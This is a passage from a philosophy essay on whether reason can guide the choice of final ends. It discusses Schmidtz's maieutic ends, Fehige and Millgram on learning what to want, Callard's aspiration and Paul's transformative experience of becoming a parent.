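*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) describes a way to choose ends, not only means. In it, a teenager called Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She looks for a career and settles on surgery. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

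An obvious objection is that Kate then pursues surgery only as a means of having a career. Schmidtz answers that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He may have nurtured his own love of writing partly because good things happen to academics who love to write, but it doesn't follow that he will stop writing when he retires. Similarly, Kate may come to care about surgery for its own sake. Once she has settled on it, she no longer pursues the goal of finding a career, because she has achieved it.

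Kate differs from someone who becomes a surgeon for prestige. If that person stops caring about prestige, the reason for operating is gone. Kate's teenage goal has disappeared too, but only because surgery has taken its place.

Schmidtz allows that some ends aren't chosen. Most people find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. They need no reason to have these ends, though they would need one to reject them, so they can use them as a fairly stable standard for judging new ends. Kate can ask, for instance, whether she would become competent at surgery or spend her life mediocre at it.

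A Humean can accept all of this, since Kate adopts the new end because it serves ends she already has. Still, the method weakens the idea that people can reason only about means, because Kate has reasoned her way to wanting something for its own sake. But law or carpentry would also have served her wish for a career. Her other ends may favour surgery, and if they don't, she just has to pick. The same reasoning could lead a young swindler looking for a vocation to settle on fraud.

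### Learning what to want

People also change their ends in response to experience. Suppose Deniz opens the restaurant he has wanted since boyhood. After six months, he finds the evenings tedious but looks forward to arguing with growers at the market every morning, so he sells the restaurant and starts supplying vegetables. Elijah Millgram has argued that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn from observation what is true. On this view, Deniz's boredom and pleasure are evidence about which occupation is worth his time.

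A Humean can agree that Deniz has learned something, but she may describe it differently. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes that a thing is dear to someone if fully representing it to herself would please her. A loving father who is mending a tap isn't thinking about his children, but they are dear to him because thinking of their happiness would delight him. On this account, Deniz never cared much about running a restaurant as it really is. He had been picturing a full dining room and applause, and experience gave him a more accurate picture.

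Fehige's proposal needs refining, as he says himself. A drug could make someone enthusiastic about almost anything, and a bad mood could spoil the thought of something she loves. Someone who has lived in a cosy flat for years may feel nothing when she thinks of it, because she is used to it. Fehige suggests asking how she would react when calm and sober, and whether the thought of having the flat would please her more than the thought of not having it. Before he sells, Deniz should therefore check that he isn't just exhausted.

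Understood this way, learning from experience stays within Williams's limit, because it tells Deniz about his own dispositions. The stronger claim, that pleasure shows a thing is worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are, goes beyond that limit. Someone who believes it has to explain why a torturer's pleasure isn't evidence that torture is worth wanting. A realist may say that the torturer's pleasure misleads him, but she then needs another way to find out what is valuable. The Humean avoids this problem but can't say that the torturer has learned the wrong lesson from what he enjoys.

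### Whether Jane's reasons are internal

Callard argues that proleptic reasons fall outside Williams's limit. Learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so no sound extrapolation from Jane's present desires will lead to it. Callard compares Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, while Anne aspires to appreciate music more, and only Anne has a reason to take the class. If their desire for music is equally strong, it can't explain why only Anne has that reason.

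But Anne is dissatisfied and Sue isn't, and Williams would count dissatisfaction as part of Anne's S. Anne may be curious about what she is missing, or wish she could share her brother's enthusiasm. She can deliberate from these motives to enrolling, but she has to go and listen to come to love a late Beethoven quartet, because she can't deliberate her way to that. Schmidtz's distinction fits her case, since she chooses to develop the end partly out of curiosity but, if the class works, will listen for the sake of the music.

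Callard expects opponents to say that either Anne's existing values are firm enough to guide her or the change is something that happens to her. Callard's counterexample is university students, who go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting. They differ from an ideal shopper, who knows what she wants before she enters the shop, and from small children, whose parents and teachers can properly decide for them. Callard's best teacher used to listen to her answer and then tell her to add another sentence, and she was surprised to find she had one.

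The comparison shows that people can take an active part in forming ends they couldn't have described in advance, but not that they do so without relying on anything they already care about. A student with no curiosity, no interest in approval and no wish for a fuller life would have little reason to add another sentence. Callard may be right that these motives don't amount to valuing literature or physics, but Williams's limit requires only that they lead her to take part.

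### Deciding to become a parent

L. A. Paul raises a difficulty for choices with larger effects, such as having a first child, which she calls a transformative experience. In an account quoted by the Stanford Humanities Center, Paul and John Quiggin say that such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have known beforehand, and that this can lead to significant changes in her values and preferences.

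Both changes cause trouble for the simple model of choice, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. In an example with invented figures, Nadia, who has no children, is deciding whether to have one.

| Whose preferences | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's now | 8 | 5 |
| Nadia's if she becomes a parent | 4 | 9 |

Nadia's present preferences favor staying childless, but the preferences she would have as a parent favor having the child. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whom Callard discusses, argued that a choice like this involves two personalities, and that it is arbitrary to decide by the preferences of either. She didn't call the choice irrational, because she thought there was no rational way to make it. Paul's problem is worse, because Nadia can't fill in the table without knowing what it is like to be a parent and how much she would value it.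 Brandt's test can't help her either, since she can't vividly picture what only the experience would teach her.

Nadia's present ends determine how much weight to give to the contentment of a very different later self. One could instead compare each life as she would judge it while living it, which gives 8 for staying childless and 9 for having the child. The coffee calculation did this without harm because very little about the adviser would change. But suppose a pill would make Nadia give up her friends to count blades of grass, and value that life at 10. If later contentment were all that mattered, she should take the pill. She can refuse because she cares now about her friends and about what sort of person she becomes.

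Paul suggests that a person could choose rationally if she had a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Nadia, for example, might want to find out who she would become. Callard objects that this reason is too general, because it supports emigrating just as much as having a child, and someone who wants a child doesn't usually want just any great upheaval. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to Kate, who couldn't choose a career based only on her wish to have one. Kate could consult her other ends, and Nadia can do the same if she knows enough about what parenthood involves.

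Callard thinks she can know a good deal. According to Thomason's *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects earlier writers' assumption that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its own course. Thomason explains that people imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children, gradually and in fits and starts, to see what being a parent would be like. The decision to go ahead is only one part of this process. If Nadia looks after her nephew every Saturday, she may begin to enjoy things she used to find dull, such as a long explanation of a drawing. Some of the figures in the first row of the table may then change before she decides anything.

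This makes the choice much less uncertain, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Nadia can give her nephew back at six o'clock, and Jane can drop her class in the third week, but a parent can't go back to never having had a child. The parents Nadia consults may also have grown attached to a choice they can't undo, and so may the childless people. She can choose sensibly on this evidence, as people do when they accept a risky operation, without knowing that she will be glad of the result.

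### Competence that starts from what people care about

Even if nothing is valuable independently of people's attitudes, Jane can still handle her new end well or badly. By the sixth week she is bored and has to decide whether to stay. The music may bore her because it is unfamiliar, in which case the boredom will probably pass, or she may have given it a fair hearing and found that it isn't for her. She may notice that she was humming the slow movement at the bus stop, which would suggest that she is starting to like it. Her teacher, who has watched many beginners, may be better at telling which kind of boredom she has. If Jane leaves a fortnight before she would have begun to delight in the quartets, she has made a mistake about an end, though not about what is valuable apart from anyone's attitudes.

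This competence is more than skill with means, since someone who has it can form, sharpen and give up ends. A Humean who accepts this should stop saying that reason has nothing to do with ends. She can still hold that we can rationally criticise a person's end only by appealing to the person's beliefs and to other things the person cares about, or would come to care about by deliberating from those beliefs and concerns.

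The competence is also limited by where a person starts. It can't settle Rosa's choice if architecture and the shop would suit her equally well. Caligula could also have as much of this competence as Pilar. If somebody isn't curious about music or dissatisfied without it, a friend can invite him to a concert and hope something strikes him, but can't show him that staying home is irrational.

Some philosophers hope to go further by asking what it is to be an agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, written thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith gives up the earlier book's answer to whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. He now thinks the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising answer. If being an agent committed everyone to certain ends, Caligula would be committed to them too, and a critic could object to his cruelty without first persuading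 him that suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks. But to avoid the difficulty that faced Nozick's conditions, the argument would have to show that Caligula must value in other people the abilities he needs to act.
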